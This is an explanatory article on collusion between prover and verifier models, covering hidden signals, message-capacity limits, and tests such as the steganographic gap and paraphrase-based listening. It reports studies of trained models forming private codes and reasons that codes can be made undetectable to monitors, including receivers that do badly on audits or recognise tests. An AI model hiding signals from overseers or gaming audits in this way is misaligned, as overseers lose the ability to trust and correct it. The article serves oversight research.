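# Limiting message vocabulary to restrict collusion between prover and verifier models

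## What are prover and verifier models, and how can they collude?

A prover is a model that sees a problem in full and sends a message meant to support an answer to it. A verifier is a model that reads the message and reaches a verdict, and it is usually weaker than the prover or sees less of the problem. The names come from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is an exchange between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a trusted verifier with limited computing power. In machine learning, both are neural networks. The hope is that people who cannot understand how a powerful model works can still rely on its answer once a simpler model has checked it.

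An overseer is the person or trusted system that reads the messages and relies on them to mean what they appear to mean. However, training usually scores the verdict, not the overseer's understanding. The prover and verifier can therefore settle into a private convention, a mapping from messages to meanings that both follow. Under this convention, the verifier can keep getting answers right while the messages give the overseer no real reason for any of them. This is collusion, whether or not either model intends it. The information passed this way is called a hidden signal because the verifier can use it but the overseer cannot read it from the message.

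The room for such signals depends on the message space, the set of all messages the rules allow. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of all text strings under a certain length, which is an enormous set. Shrinking the message space seems like the obvious countermeasure. How much collusion there is to counter depends on what each model is rewarded for, which differs between prover-verifier settings.

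### Games, debates and explanations

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took the proof setting most literally. The prover reads an input *x* and sends a message *z*. The verifier uses *z* and what it can work out from *x* to assign a probability to each answer. Its loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where *y* is the true answer, so training pushes it towards being right. The prover's loss is −log *p*(*y′* | *x*, *z*), where *p* is still the verifier's probability but *y′* is an answer fixed in advance. In a yes-or-no problem, *y′* is always "yes". The two losses are therefore the same when the true answer is "yes", but when it is "no", lowering one raises the other.

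Whether the result deserves trust depends on completeness and soundness. Completeness is how often the verifier is right when a helpful prover sends the message, and soundness is how often it avoids a wrong verdict when an adversarial prover does. Both depend on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy before the verifier does, its best strategy is to send nothing informative. If the verifier knows the problem before it commits, it can hard-code the answer. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first and the problem comes afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Simultaneous play also has those protocols among its equilibria, along with useless ones such as a verifier that ignores every message. The proof assumes a prover that sends one message and never randomises, and Hammond and Adam-Day showed that the correspondence fails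 without these restrictions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), later work has mainly used such games to train models to produce outputs that a weaker verifier can check more easily.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses two provers, called debaters, and one verifier, called the judge. The debaters defend opposing statements within a length limit, and when one wins, the other loses.

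In an explanation protocol, a selector (the prover) reads a whole input, such as a product review, and passes on a small part of it, called the rationale. A predictor (the verifier) then classifies the input from the rationale alone. In the basic version, both networks train to maximise the predictor's accuracy, with extra penalties that keep the rationale short and in one piece. This design is attractive because it guarantees that words outside the rationale cannot have contributed to the prediction, since the predictor never saw them. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion".

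### Which rewards make a private code pay

If both models earn their reward from the verifier's accuracy, using a private code doesn't reduce that reward. The prover can often work out the answer itself, so the most direct way to get a correct verdict is to send that answer in any form the verifier can recognize. Basic explanation protocols reward both models this way. They would not count as prover-verifier games under Hammond and Adam-Day's definition, which requires at least one prover and one verifier to have different objectives. This requirement is fairly weak, since two objectives can differ and still agree on most inputs.

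Anil and colleagues measured the effect of changing the reward. In their simplest task, the prover reads a single bit and sends one of 16 tokens, and the verifier must name the bit from the token alone. The prover may not send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1. Token 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, but most other tokens prove nothing because the prover may send them in either case. The researchers trained one pair under the game's rewards and another with fully shared goals. They then froze each verifier and trained a prover only to make it answer "yes". Both verifiers still accepted every true case, but precision was 1.0 for the game-trained verifier and 0.0 for the collaborative one.

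Precision is the share of acceptances that are correct, so a precision of zero cannot be right if the verifier accepts every true case. The captions to the same results use the term specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects. That reading makes sense, and it means the collaborative verifier accepted every false claim put to it. The pattern held in a visual task where the answer depends on the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 image. The verifier can process only part of the image, and the prover's message indicates where to look. The game-trained verifier scored 1.0 against a retrained prover and 0.99 against messages that an optimiser had tuned directly, while the collaborative verifier scored 0.0 both times.

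Signalling theory explains why codes work so poorly when the prover and verifier have opposed rewards. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) analyses a sender who always prefers the act "high" and a receiver who wants the act to match the true state. Signals are free and the receiver cannot check them. No equilibrium exists in which the signals distinguish the states, because the sender would use whatever signal triggers "high" in both states, and that signal would then carry no information. A prover that is always rewarded for "yes" is in the same position, so it can rely only on messages that the verifier can test against the problem, such as token 1. In debate, the opponent creates the same pressure, because if the judge learns to trust some turn of phrase, the debater on the wrong side gains by using it too.

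This claim is about equilibria, but training can stop outside one. For the game just described, Huttegger and colleagues report a model of a small population, with rare mutations, that spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. Their model covers populations of imitators, not neural networks, and the effect fades as the population grows. But Anil and colleagues have a similar worry about their own game, that a verifier can score well during training without checking any proof. It can do this by picking up the prover's "tell", an incidental feature of the messages that happens to go with the right answer. They therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, because a prover trained this way soon loses its tell.

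Collusion is different from deception, in which the verifier gets the answer wrong and loses reward. Anyone who has the true answers can detect deception by counting errors. This doesn't work for collusion, because the verdict is correct and both models do well at the overseer's expense.

Soundness does not rule out collusion either. Suppose that in the plus-sign task the pair had learnt to scramble the coordinates, so that the number for column 3 stood for column 7. The verifier would still inspect the right patch and reject false leads, and no adversarial prover could fool it, but a person reading the numbers as ordinary coordinates would look in the wrong place. Anil and colleagues established what their messages pointed to by plotting where the verifier looked. Rewarding the prover for misleading the verifier removes codes that convey only a verdict, but it does much less to stop the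 pair from communicating real evidence in a private notation.

### The comma and the full stop

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of a code that conveys only the verdict, and uses the word "collude" for it. A selector and a predictor classify texts into two classes. The selector shows the predictor a single comma for class 0 and a single full stop for class 1.

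Suppose the texts are reviews, half negative (class 0) and half positive (class 1), and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The presence of a full stop is then no evidence of the class, because a review that contains one still has a one-half chance of being positive. Now suppose the selector reads each review, works out its class, and picks a comma as the rationale if the review is negative or a full stop if it is positive. If the selector classifies every review correctly, a review whose rationale is a full stop is positive with probability 1. The predictor can recover the class from a two-line lookup table, so its uncertainty drops from one bit to zero and its accuracy matches the selector's. The loss is as low as possible, and the length penalty does not discourage this strategy because the rationale is only one symbol long.

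The selector, the network whose reasoning nobody can see, now does the classifying. The overseer learns that the model called a review positive because of a full stop. Certification of exclusion, the guarantee that excluded words did not affect the prediction, also fails. The predictor never saw those words, but the selector did, and they determined which mark it showed.

A lone full stop would at least look odd to an overseer. The models could replace the punctuation marks with two words that nearly every beer review contains, such as "carbonation" for positive and "finish" for negative. The code would work just as well, but the overseer would see a message that resembles a reason.

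The selector and predictor can also form a code from the features that the selector hides. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, imagine a model in which temperature alone determines ice cream sales, with sales at 25°C and above and none below. The predictor receives a zero in place of each hidden feature, and the selector incurs a small penalty for each feature it shows. The pair can reduce the penalty if the selector hides the temperature on every warm day and the predictor treats the zero as "warm". Predictions stay accurate, but on warm days the list of important features omits temperature, the only one that matters.

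Liu and colleagues found the punctuation code, or something close to it, in a real system. For a review that was positive about a beer's appearance, a standard selector returned "." as its whole rationale, and the predictor correctly answered "positive". They call this example cherry-picked, but they also ran a broader test in which a selector picked 10% of each review at random, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real sentiment.

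That is weaker evidence of collusion than it may seem, because a working code has to carry over to new reviews and the 95% did not. But the test does show that the predictor will associate a label with almost any pattern, which is enough for a code to start forming. If full stops appear slightly more often in the rationales of positive reviews, the predictor starts to rely on them. The selector then gets more reward for including them, which strengthens the correlation. Chang and colleagues try to break this loop by adding a rival selector, which is rewarded when the predictor mistakes its rationales from texts of one class for rationales from the other.

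### Why no intent is needed

The philosopher David Lewis described the general situation in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get the same payoff. A signalling system is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with which the receiver always picks the right act. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) sets out the smallest case, with two states, two messages and two acts. This case has two signalling systems, which differ only in which message is used for which state.

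Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that switching the messages around in the same way for sender and receiver leaves the payoffs unchanged, so no perfect code is better than another. With ten states and ten signals there are 10!, or 3,628,800, perfect codes, and the one that matches a human dictionary earns the same reward as the rest. Each is an equilibrium, since a player who departs from it alone only loses. Lewis likewise treats a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one that sustains itself and needs no explicit agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). He also required common knowledge among the participants, but a pair of networks can share a code without it.

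Very simple learners find these codes. In the model that Huttegger and colleagues describe, the sender has an urn for each of two equally likely states, holding balls marked with signals A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls marked with the two states. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and guesses the state marked on the ball. If the guess is correct, both put their ball back with a duplicate. Otherwise the urns stay as they were. Neither player plans, but the process ends in a signalling system with probability one, and early luck determines which system. With more states, the learners can get stuck in partial codes, where two states share a signal. Joint training of a selector and a predictor is a much larger process with the same shared reward, and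 that reward doesn't favour a code that people can read.

### The prisoners' problem

The problem of hiding signals from an overseer predates prover and verifier models. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described it with a story about two accomplices in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he can read everything. They need to plan an escape, so they look for a way to hide their plans in letters that seem innocent.

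To verify a nuclear test ban, monitoring equipment on a country's soil would send out data, and the host country would insist on decrypting each transmission to check that it contained only the agreed report. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how that check can fail if there are two secret keys where the host believes there is one, and a report encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text. The host decrypts the transmission and finds exactly the expected report. The receiver encrypts that report with both keys, sees which version matches the transmission, and so reads one extra bit, which is 0 for one key and 1 for the other. In the digital signature schemes that Simmons then analyses, the hidden part makes up a third of all the bits sent, as much as the open message.

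That extra bit is an example of spare capacity, which is the information a sender can convey by choosing among messages that are all acceptable for the task. The host checked the content and found nothing wrong with it because the signal was in the choice of message. A selector and a predictor can use the comma and the full stop in the same way, but they only have to train together, whereas the prisoners conspire beforehand.

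An overseer can restrict what messages contain without blocking them altogether. A feature limit caps how many words, pixels or concepts the prover may show. A fixed vocabulary makes the prover choose from a list of symbols or concepts that someone else drew up before training and that neither model can change. In paraphrasing, a separate model, the paraphraser, rewrites the message before the verifier reads it, aiming to keep the meaning but remove any hidden code. The strictest restriction is a canonical form, a rule that gives each permitted meaning exactly one permitted message. Under such a rule, the test-ban monitors would have had only one valid encryption for each report.

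## How much can a message of a given size hide?

If the rules allow only one possible message, the verifier learns nothing from receiving it. If they allow two, the prover can convey one bit by choosing between them, and each further doubling of the message space adds another bit. A message from a message space M can therefore carry at most log₂|M| bits. This limit holds for any code the models use, and it covers everything the message conveys, whether or not the overseer can read it.

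*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) analyzes how much a program leaks when it reads a secret and produces an output. The same reasoning applies to a prover. If the prover always sends the same message for the same secret, its messages divide the possible secrets into groups, one per message, and the verifier learns only which group the secret is in. In Smith's example, the secret is a 32-bit number and the program outputs its last five bits. Each of the 32 possible outputs leaves 2²⁷ candidates, so the program leaks 5 bits.

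The information that a message Z gives about a secret S is their mutual information, I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. H(Z | S) is zero if the prover never randomises and positive if it does, so the information cannot exceed H(Z). H(Z) is at most log₂|M|, which it reaches when all messages in M are equally frequent.

A text of n symbols from a vocabulary of V symbols can take Vⁿ forms, so its capacity is n·log₂V bits. A prover that shows exactly k of d features can choose among C(d,k) = d!/(k!(d−k)!) selections, for a capacity of log₂C(d,k) bits. In the table below, a token is a word or word fragment that a language model reads and writes.

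| What the prover may send | Number of messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A comma or a full stop | 2 | 1 |
| The position of 1 pixel out of 784 | 784 | 9.6 |
| 7 of 14 table columns | 3,432 | 11.7 |
| The positions of 6 pixels out of 784 | about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 48 |
| 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10²³⁵ | 780 |
| 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | 997 |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | 1,561 |

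The amount of information a message can hide is proportional to its length but only to the logarithm of its vocabulary size. Cutting the vocabulary fifty-fold, from 50,000 words to 1,000, removes 36% of this capacity, while halving the length removes 50%. To remove 50% by restricting vocabulary alone, the overseer would have to cut it to about 224 words.

Feature limits behave less intuitively. Seven out of 14 is the worst number to pick, because no other number of columns gives the prover as many selections. Showing three columns brings the capacity down to 8.5 bits. Showing 13 brings it down to 3.8, since choosing one column to hide offers as many options as choosing one to show. A limit of "at most seven" is looser than "exactly seven" and leaves 13.3 bits, when no limit at all would leave 14. Order matters too. If the prover could list its six pixels in any order it liked, it would gain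 another 9.5 bits, and a rule that sorts the list takes them away without touching the content. (These figures cover positions only. The verifier also sees what is in the chosen columns or pixels, but the input fixes those values and the prover can't change them.)

The limit holds only if M includes everything the verifier can observe. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes timing channels, in which the response is always the same and its arrival time carries the signal. A prover that can choose among four distinguishable delays can send two extra bits, whatever the vocabulary.

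Refusals also count as possible messages. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) considers a filter between a language model and the software it controls. The filter passes requests that use a capability on a declared list D and replaces every other request with a single "deny". The filter's capacity is log₂(|D|+1) bits per request, with the extra one for the denial, so a list of seven capabilities leaves 3 bits. This kind of limit needs no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if an attacker has written the model's instructions.

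### One bit is enough for a verdict

A yes-or-no verdict takes one bit, and a verdict with K possible answers takes log₂K bits. A prover and verifier can therefore collude on a binary task in any message space that has two distinguishable messages, using one for "yes" and the other for "no". To rule this out by size alone, the overseer would have to allow only one message, and then the prover would be no help. The smallest message space in the table, a choice of 7 columns out of 14, could carry 11 yes-or-no verdicts at once.

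Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that one model can convey an answer to another through a very small message. They applied L2X, an explanation method that trains a selector and a predictor together, to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Although the selector could show the predictor only one pixel of each image, the predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time.

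One pixel of a handwritten digit reveals very little about which digit it is, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position. The position can carry 9.6 bits, which is more than enough. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits, and doing so with 96% accuracy takes at least 2.95 bits, by Fano's inequality.

Jethani and colleagues also proved a lemma suggesting that feature limits can encourage this kind of code instead of preventing it. The lemma applies when the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than features, and the training penalty rises with the number of features shown. The pair's best strategy is then to show at most one feature and use its position to encode the label. Real evidence may be spread over many features, but a code needs only one, so the penalty favours the code. The lemma doesn't guarantee that training reaches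 this optimum, though the L2X result suggests that training can get close.

When the label is uncertain, the pair can use the leftover positions to convey confidence. The predictor can treat each position as an index into a list of probabilities, so 784 positions and ten digits allow about 78 levels of confidence for each digit.

Security engineers faced a similar problem with covert channels, which are communication channels that a computer system was not designed to have. They traditionally judged a channel by its long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang constructed a two-symbol channel whose first use takes 1 clock tick, with each later use taking twice as long as the one before. This doubling makes its long-run rate zero, but the channel can still send a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

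They concluded that capacity is a good measure for long files but not for short, sensitive messages. For those they proposed a "small message criterion", which sets how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes fixed-source systems, whose security fails once a small fixed amount has leaked, from continuous-source systems, whose security fails only if the leak rate is high enough. Collusion on a verdict is a fixed-source problem in which the fixed amount is a single bit.

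### Where size does matter

A size limit starts to help when the hidden signal is larger than the message. A 100-token message can hold six 256-bit encryption keys. A prover that can only choose six pixels would need six messages to send one key, and a prover that can only choose seven columns out of 14 would need 22. A one-megabyte file would take about 5,100 messages of 100 tokens or 680,000 column selections. When a signal needs many messages, cutting the capacity of each one lengthens the transfer in proportion, which gives the overseer more chances to notice it.

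There can also be more possible verdicts than messages. The position of one pixel can encode a digit, but it cannot encode every one of 1,000 kinds of object, because there are only 784 positions. If all 1,000 kinds are equally common, the pair can still assign a position to each of 784 kinds, get those right every time, and reach 78.4% accuracy. In general, a message chosen from |M| possibilities can raise the receiver's chance of guessing a secret in one try at most |M|-fold.

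Small leaks also add up over a conversation. In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) gives the rule that if turn t leaks at most bₜ bits, given everything said before it, then a conversation of T turns leaks at most b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T bits. The rule holds even if the sender adapts each message to the earlier ones, as a competent colluder would. A limit that seems strict for one message can therefore allow a large leak over a conversation. At one bit per turn, the 256-bit key could leak in full after 256 turns, and at a tenth of a bit per turn, after 2,560.

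An overseer can slow this down by clearing the verifier's memory between problems, so that it can't assemble a long secret from many short messages. But this doesn't stop the prover from passing verdicts, because each verdict takes only one bit, which the prover can send with that problem's message.

### Total capacity and spare capacity

Nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token messages are gibberish, and a prover that sent gibberish would alarm the overseer. The capacity the prover can use without attracting attention, its spare capacity, can be far below the total.

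Suppose that in a 100-word explanation, 20 of the words each have one equally good synonym, and three of the sentences can come in any order. There are then 2²⁰ × 6 acceptable versions, so the choice of version can hide 22.6 bits. Moving to a vocabulary of 1,000 words might remove all the synonyms and leave only the 2.6 bits in the sentence order, or it might keep both words of every pair and change nothing. The table would show the same 36% drop in total capacity in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much a smaller vocabulary helps.

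The number of acceptable messages also determines how well a prover can hide a code. Suppose a prover and verifier have randomly split the 3,432 column selections into two halves, one meaning "yes" and the other "no", and the overseer would find ten of the selections reasonable in a particular case. The chance that none of those ten has the meaning the prover wants is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the prover can almost always send its verdict with a selection that looks reasonable. If the overseer would accept only one selection, the prover has to send that one, and it will have the wrong meaning half the time.

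Tailor defines hidden leakage as the conditional mutual information I(S; T | A), where S is the hidden information, T is the transcript, and A is the information the sender may openly convey. This equals H(S | A) − H(S | A, T), the amount by which the transcript reduces uncertainty about S for someone who already knows A.

The measured leakage depends on what the overseer puts into A. In the comma and full stop example, S is the class of the review. If A is only what an ordinary reader would gather from the rationale, it reveals nothing about the class, and the leakage is the full one bit. If the overseer instead puts the whole review into A, on the grounds that the selector may convey anything in it, the leakage is zero by definition because the text already determines the class, and the collusion goes unmeasured. The definition works well for a smuggled key, which has nothing to do with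 the task, but for verdicts without reasons, A has to be what the message openly says.

Mutual information is also an average, which can hide a serious leak. Smith compares two programs that read a secret number of, say, 16 bits. One outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and outputs "1" otherwise. The other always outputs the last three bits. The first program leaks less on average, about 2.17 bits compared with 3, but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Someone who sees the second program's output has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of guessing the secret. Smith therefore recommends measuring the chance that an adversary guesses the secret in one try. The leak is at most log₂|M| bits under that measure too.

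The bounds so far are upper limits, but Tailor also gives a lower limit. If the rules leave m equally acceptable alternatives and no tie-break, colluders can still send about log₂m bits per turn, or 3 bits with eight acceptable plans. The result assumes that the hidden states are equally likely and that the receiver decodes them almost without error, so it describes what a pair could do and is not evidence that trained models do it. It does establish that making messages shorter or plainer cannot close the channel while equally acceptable alternatives remain.

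Tailor sorts a message's spare bits by the kind of choice that creates them. For example, a software agent might report a tool, a priority and a decision at each turn. If the tool has two interchangeable names, the choice of name can hide 1 bit. Putting the three fields in any order can hide 2.6 bits, and choosing among four equally good plans can hide 2, for a total of 5.6. A strict format with one name per tool and one order for the fields removes 3.6 of these bits. The other 2 remain because the plans differ in content, and no formatting rule can remove that difference. Tailor's protocol therefore adds a public rule for choosing among equally good plans. A paraphraser instead adds noise to the choice of wording, and the number of bits that survive has to be measured by experiment.

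### What short messages cannot prove

Limits on the message also restrict an honest prover. The simplest case is a verifier that sees the whole problem, receives one message of b bits, and checks it by a fixed procedure. Such a verifier could try all 2ᵇ messages on its own and see whether any of them passes. With 3,432 possible messages this is easy, so the prover saves it little work. With 3.2 × 10¹⁴ the prover's help is worth a lot more. (This reasoning does not carry over to explanation protocols, where the predictor has no full problem to test messages against.)

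Goldreich and Håstad (1997) proved in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* that letting the verifier ask random questions mostly doesn't get around this. They represented all possible conversations as a tree. The value of a branching point is the average over the verifier's random choices if the verifier speaks there, or the maximum over the prover's possible messages if the prover does, since the prover picks whatever serves it best. The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can get the claim accepted, which is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one.

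If the prover and verifier exchange at most c bits in total, the tree of possible conversations has at most about 2ᶜ branching points, not counting the verifier's private randomness, for which a random sample is enough. A computer working alone can therefore estimate the value at the root and settle the claim. The running time is a polynomial in the input length multiplied by 2 to the power of a constant times c. If c grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input length, the running time is polynomial, and the verifier does not need a prover.

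A nearly identical result holds if only the prover's bits are limited, as long as the verifier reveals its random choices. If the verifier keeps them secret, a single bit from the prover can prove some hard claims. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To test a claim that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could have come from either one, so the prover is right only half the time.

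That bit has no spare capacity, because only one answer passes. A prover that used it to signal something unrelated would fail the test half the time. But this protection lasts only while the verifier applies the test as written, and a verifier trained together with the prover can drop the test and read the bit as the verdict.

Goldreich and Håstad conjectured that such short proofs do not exist for NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Drawing up a timetable without clashes is a typical example. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) gave strong support for the conjecture. It showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if an NP-complete problem had interactive proofs with a fixed number of messages, in which the number of bits sent by the prover grew only logarithmically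 with the size of the problem. The hierarchy is an infinite series of problem classes that complexity theorists believe to be distinct. The paper also showed that, for a suitable range of error rates, the problems provable with one bit from the prover are exactly those with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal almost nothing except that the claim is true.

These theorems describe how message length must grow with problem size for the worst possible inputs, so they don't show that 100 tokens are too few for any particular task. They also require soundness against provers with unlimited computing power, and proofs can be much shorter without that requirement. As Goldreich and Håstad explain, Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that every problem in NP has a protocol with very short messages if the prover's computing power is limited and certain hash functions are secure. A hash function turns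 data into a short fingerprint, and it is secure here if nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Short messages help an overseer, but messages made largely of fingerprints don't read as reasons.

Adding an opponent is another way around the limit. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. One debater writes down the result of every step of a computation. The other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a million steps, that is 20 bits for the pointer and 3 for the values. They prove that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, a class that includes all of NP.

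A judge that sees only those 23 bits can receive a hidden signal of at most 23 bits. But the first debater has written a million bits, and a judge model that reads the whole transcript receives all of them.

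## How can one tell whether a hidden signal is being used?

Counting bits shows how much hidden information a prover could send a verifier, but an overseer also needs to know whether a particular pair is sending any. Reading the messages would catch a rationale that consists of a single full stop, but not a well-made code, because coded messages can look exactly like ordinary ones.

The standard measure of how much coded messages differ from ordinary ones is the relative entropy ε between their distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) sketches a proof that a monitor shown one message of each kind can pick out the coded one with probability at most 1/2 + √(ε/2), which is 60% when ε is 0.02. When ε is zero, the monitor can only guess. Language models make codes with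 zero ε possible for any two parties that share a secret key.

An overseer may also have no ordinary messages to compare with. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting a sample of innocent model reasoning requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent. Odd wording is also inconclusive. OpenAI's o3 has produced reasoning with very strange word choices, and it is unclear whether these are a code or a harmless by-product of training.

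However, a code is only useful if it changes what the receiver does. The overseer can therefore look for evidence in the verifier's behaviour.

### What a message is worth to each reader

Anwar and colleagues compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The overseer first picks an audit task, which is a question with known answers, such as the verdict itself. Each model attempts the task without the message and then with it. The improvement is the message's usable information for that model:

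I = U(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − U(*Y* | *X*)

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *X* is what the model sees anyway, *Z* is the message, and *U* is the best average score the model can reach. Usable information differs from mutual information because it depends on the reader. A message in French gives no usable information to a model that knows only English, however much information it contains.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, I_rec − I_sen. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is the share of the message's value that only the receiver can use. In the comma and full stop example, the predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, so I_rec is 0.5. A sentinel learns nothing from a full stop, so I_sen is 0 and the normalised gap is 1. The code carries only one bit, but the gap measures a signal's usefulness rather than its length,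 so it suits verdict codes, which limits on message size cannot rule out.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a task in which a model follows a series of coin flips in writing and then names the side that ends up on top. They trained one model to reason in plain words, one to use a codeword for each side of the coin, and one to use two interchangeable codewords for each side. The model with the larger code gained 0.52 in accuracy from its own reasoning. The model with the smaller code, which contains half of the codewords, gained 0.37 from the same reasoning, so the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. With the model that reasoned in plain words as the sentinel, the gap was 0.92, which means this model gained only about 0.04.

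The number of unknown codewords does not predict the gap well. The plain-speaking model also met two unfamiliar words when it read the smaller code, but the gap was 0.70 instead of 0.29. A reader that knows half of a code can apparently work out much of the rest.

In these tests, the same model wrote the reasoning and read it back, whereas a prover writes for a separate verifier. Anwar and colleagues consider the extension to a separate sender and receiver trivial, but they did not test it on the coin flips.

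### A signal that anyone can read

A message can openly carry information it shouldn't. To check that the gap distinguishes this from a hidden signal, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its summary alone. The training data were biased: English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Comparing income with expenses predicted only 70% of these decisions. The training penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The model reached about 90% accuracy, so it was using the tone to decide.

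The untrained version of the model served as the sentinel. Both models predicted the loan decision from the summary with 88% accuracy, but the normalised gap was −1 because the sentinel started from a lower score and gained twice as much (0.22 compared with 0.11). The signal was unfair to the applicants, but any capable reader could pick it up from the tone.

The result was less reassuring when the audit task was to name the applicant's nationality. The summary helped neither model do this, so the gap was zero even though nationality had determined the tone. An overseer who ran only this audit would have missed the bias. Anwar and colleagues also note that in the earlier experiment they built on, the model began with a readable tone and moved to a private code after much more training. A gap of zero at one stage of training therefore doesn't guarantee a gap of zero later.

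### Where the gap goes wrong

A gap can appear without any code if the sentinel is a worse reader than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues planted a code in the formatting of loan summaries and measured a gap of 52 percentage points, but part of this arose because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the summaries' style. When they asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which cut the gap to about 35 points. A weak sentinel can also cause a real code to be missed. On lightly encoded reasoning, a small model gained more than the receiver because it had more to learn, and the gap became negative. Repeating the test with several sentinels helps, since a gap that persists against strong readers is better evidence of a code.

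The choice of audit task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that scrambled words but left numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was predicting the answers to maths problems, because the numbers were enough to do this. It rose sharply when the task was detecting whether the text mentioned being in a test. They also proved that for any finite list of audit tasks, a message can hide something that produces no gap on any of them. Collusion on a verdict is easier to audit because the overseer knows which question to ask.

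Even a test that measures the right thing can miss a hidden signal if it leaves out information the receiver will have later. Suppose a prover and verifier flip the meaning of their hidden bit on odd-numbered days. If the test doesn't give the date, the bit is useless to both the verifier and the sentinel, so the gap is zero. In real use, the verifier has the date and can decode every verdict. The test also misses a receiver that acts on a signal only after the test has ended.

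A receiver might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which would shrink its measured gain. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how easily a system can treat test inputs differently. One common benchmark removes the words that an explanation highlights and measures how far a classifier's confidence falls. They added a component that recognises these shortened texts and lowers the confidence. On film reviews, one explanation method's score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the answers and explanations for normal reviews stayed the same. With this component, even randomly chosen words scored higher than any genuine method without it.

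### Rewording the message

Denamganaï's test needs no audit task because it measures how the receiver behaves on its own task. If the wording of a message carries a hidden code, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should change the behaviour of a receiver that can decode it, but not of one that can't.

The test takes a logged prompt that the partner received, replaces the sender's message with a paraphrase, and samples new replies. It then measures the total variation distance, ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|, between the frequencies of each action before the change (*p*) and after it (*q*). Suppose the partner keeps its price in all five replies to the original, but keeps it in one reply to the paraphrase and lowers it in four. The distance is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Replies vary by chance, so the test subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message. It repeats these steps with an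 outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public history but not the private instructions or notes. The result is the partner's change minus the outsider's.

Denamganaï ran the test in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. In four of the five kinds of market, two sellers shared a reward for their joint profit. A script wrote the first seller's messages, and in two kinds of market a small feature of their wording signaled to the second seller whether to keep or lower its price. A separate language model also read every seller's messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

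| Kind of market | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 10 of 10 |
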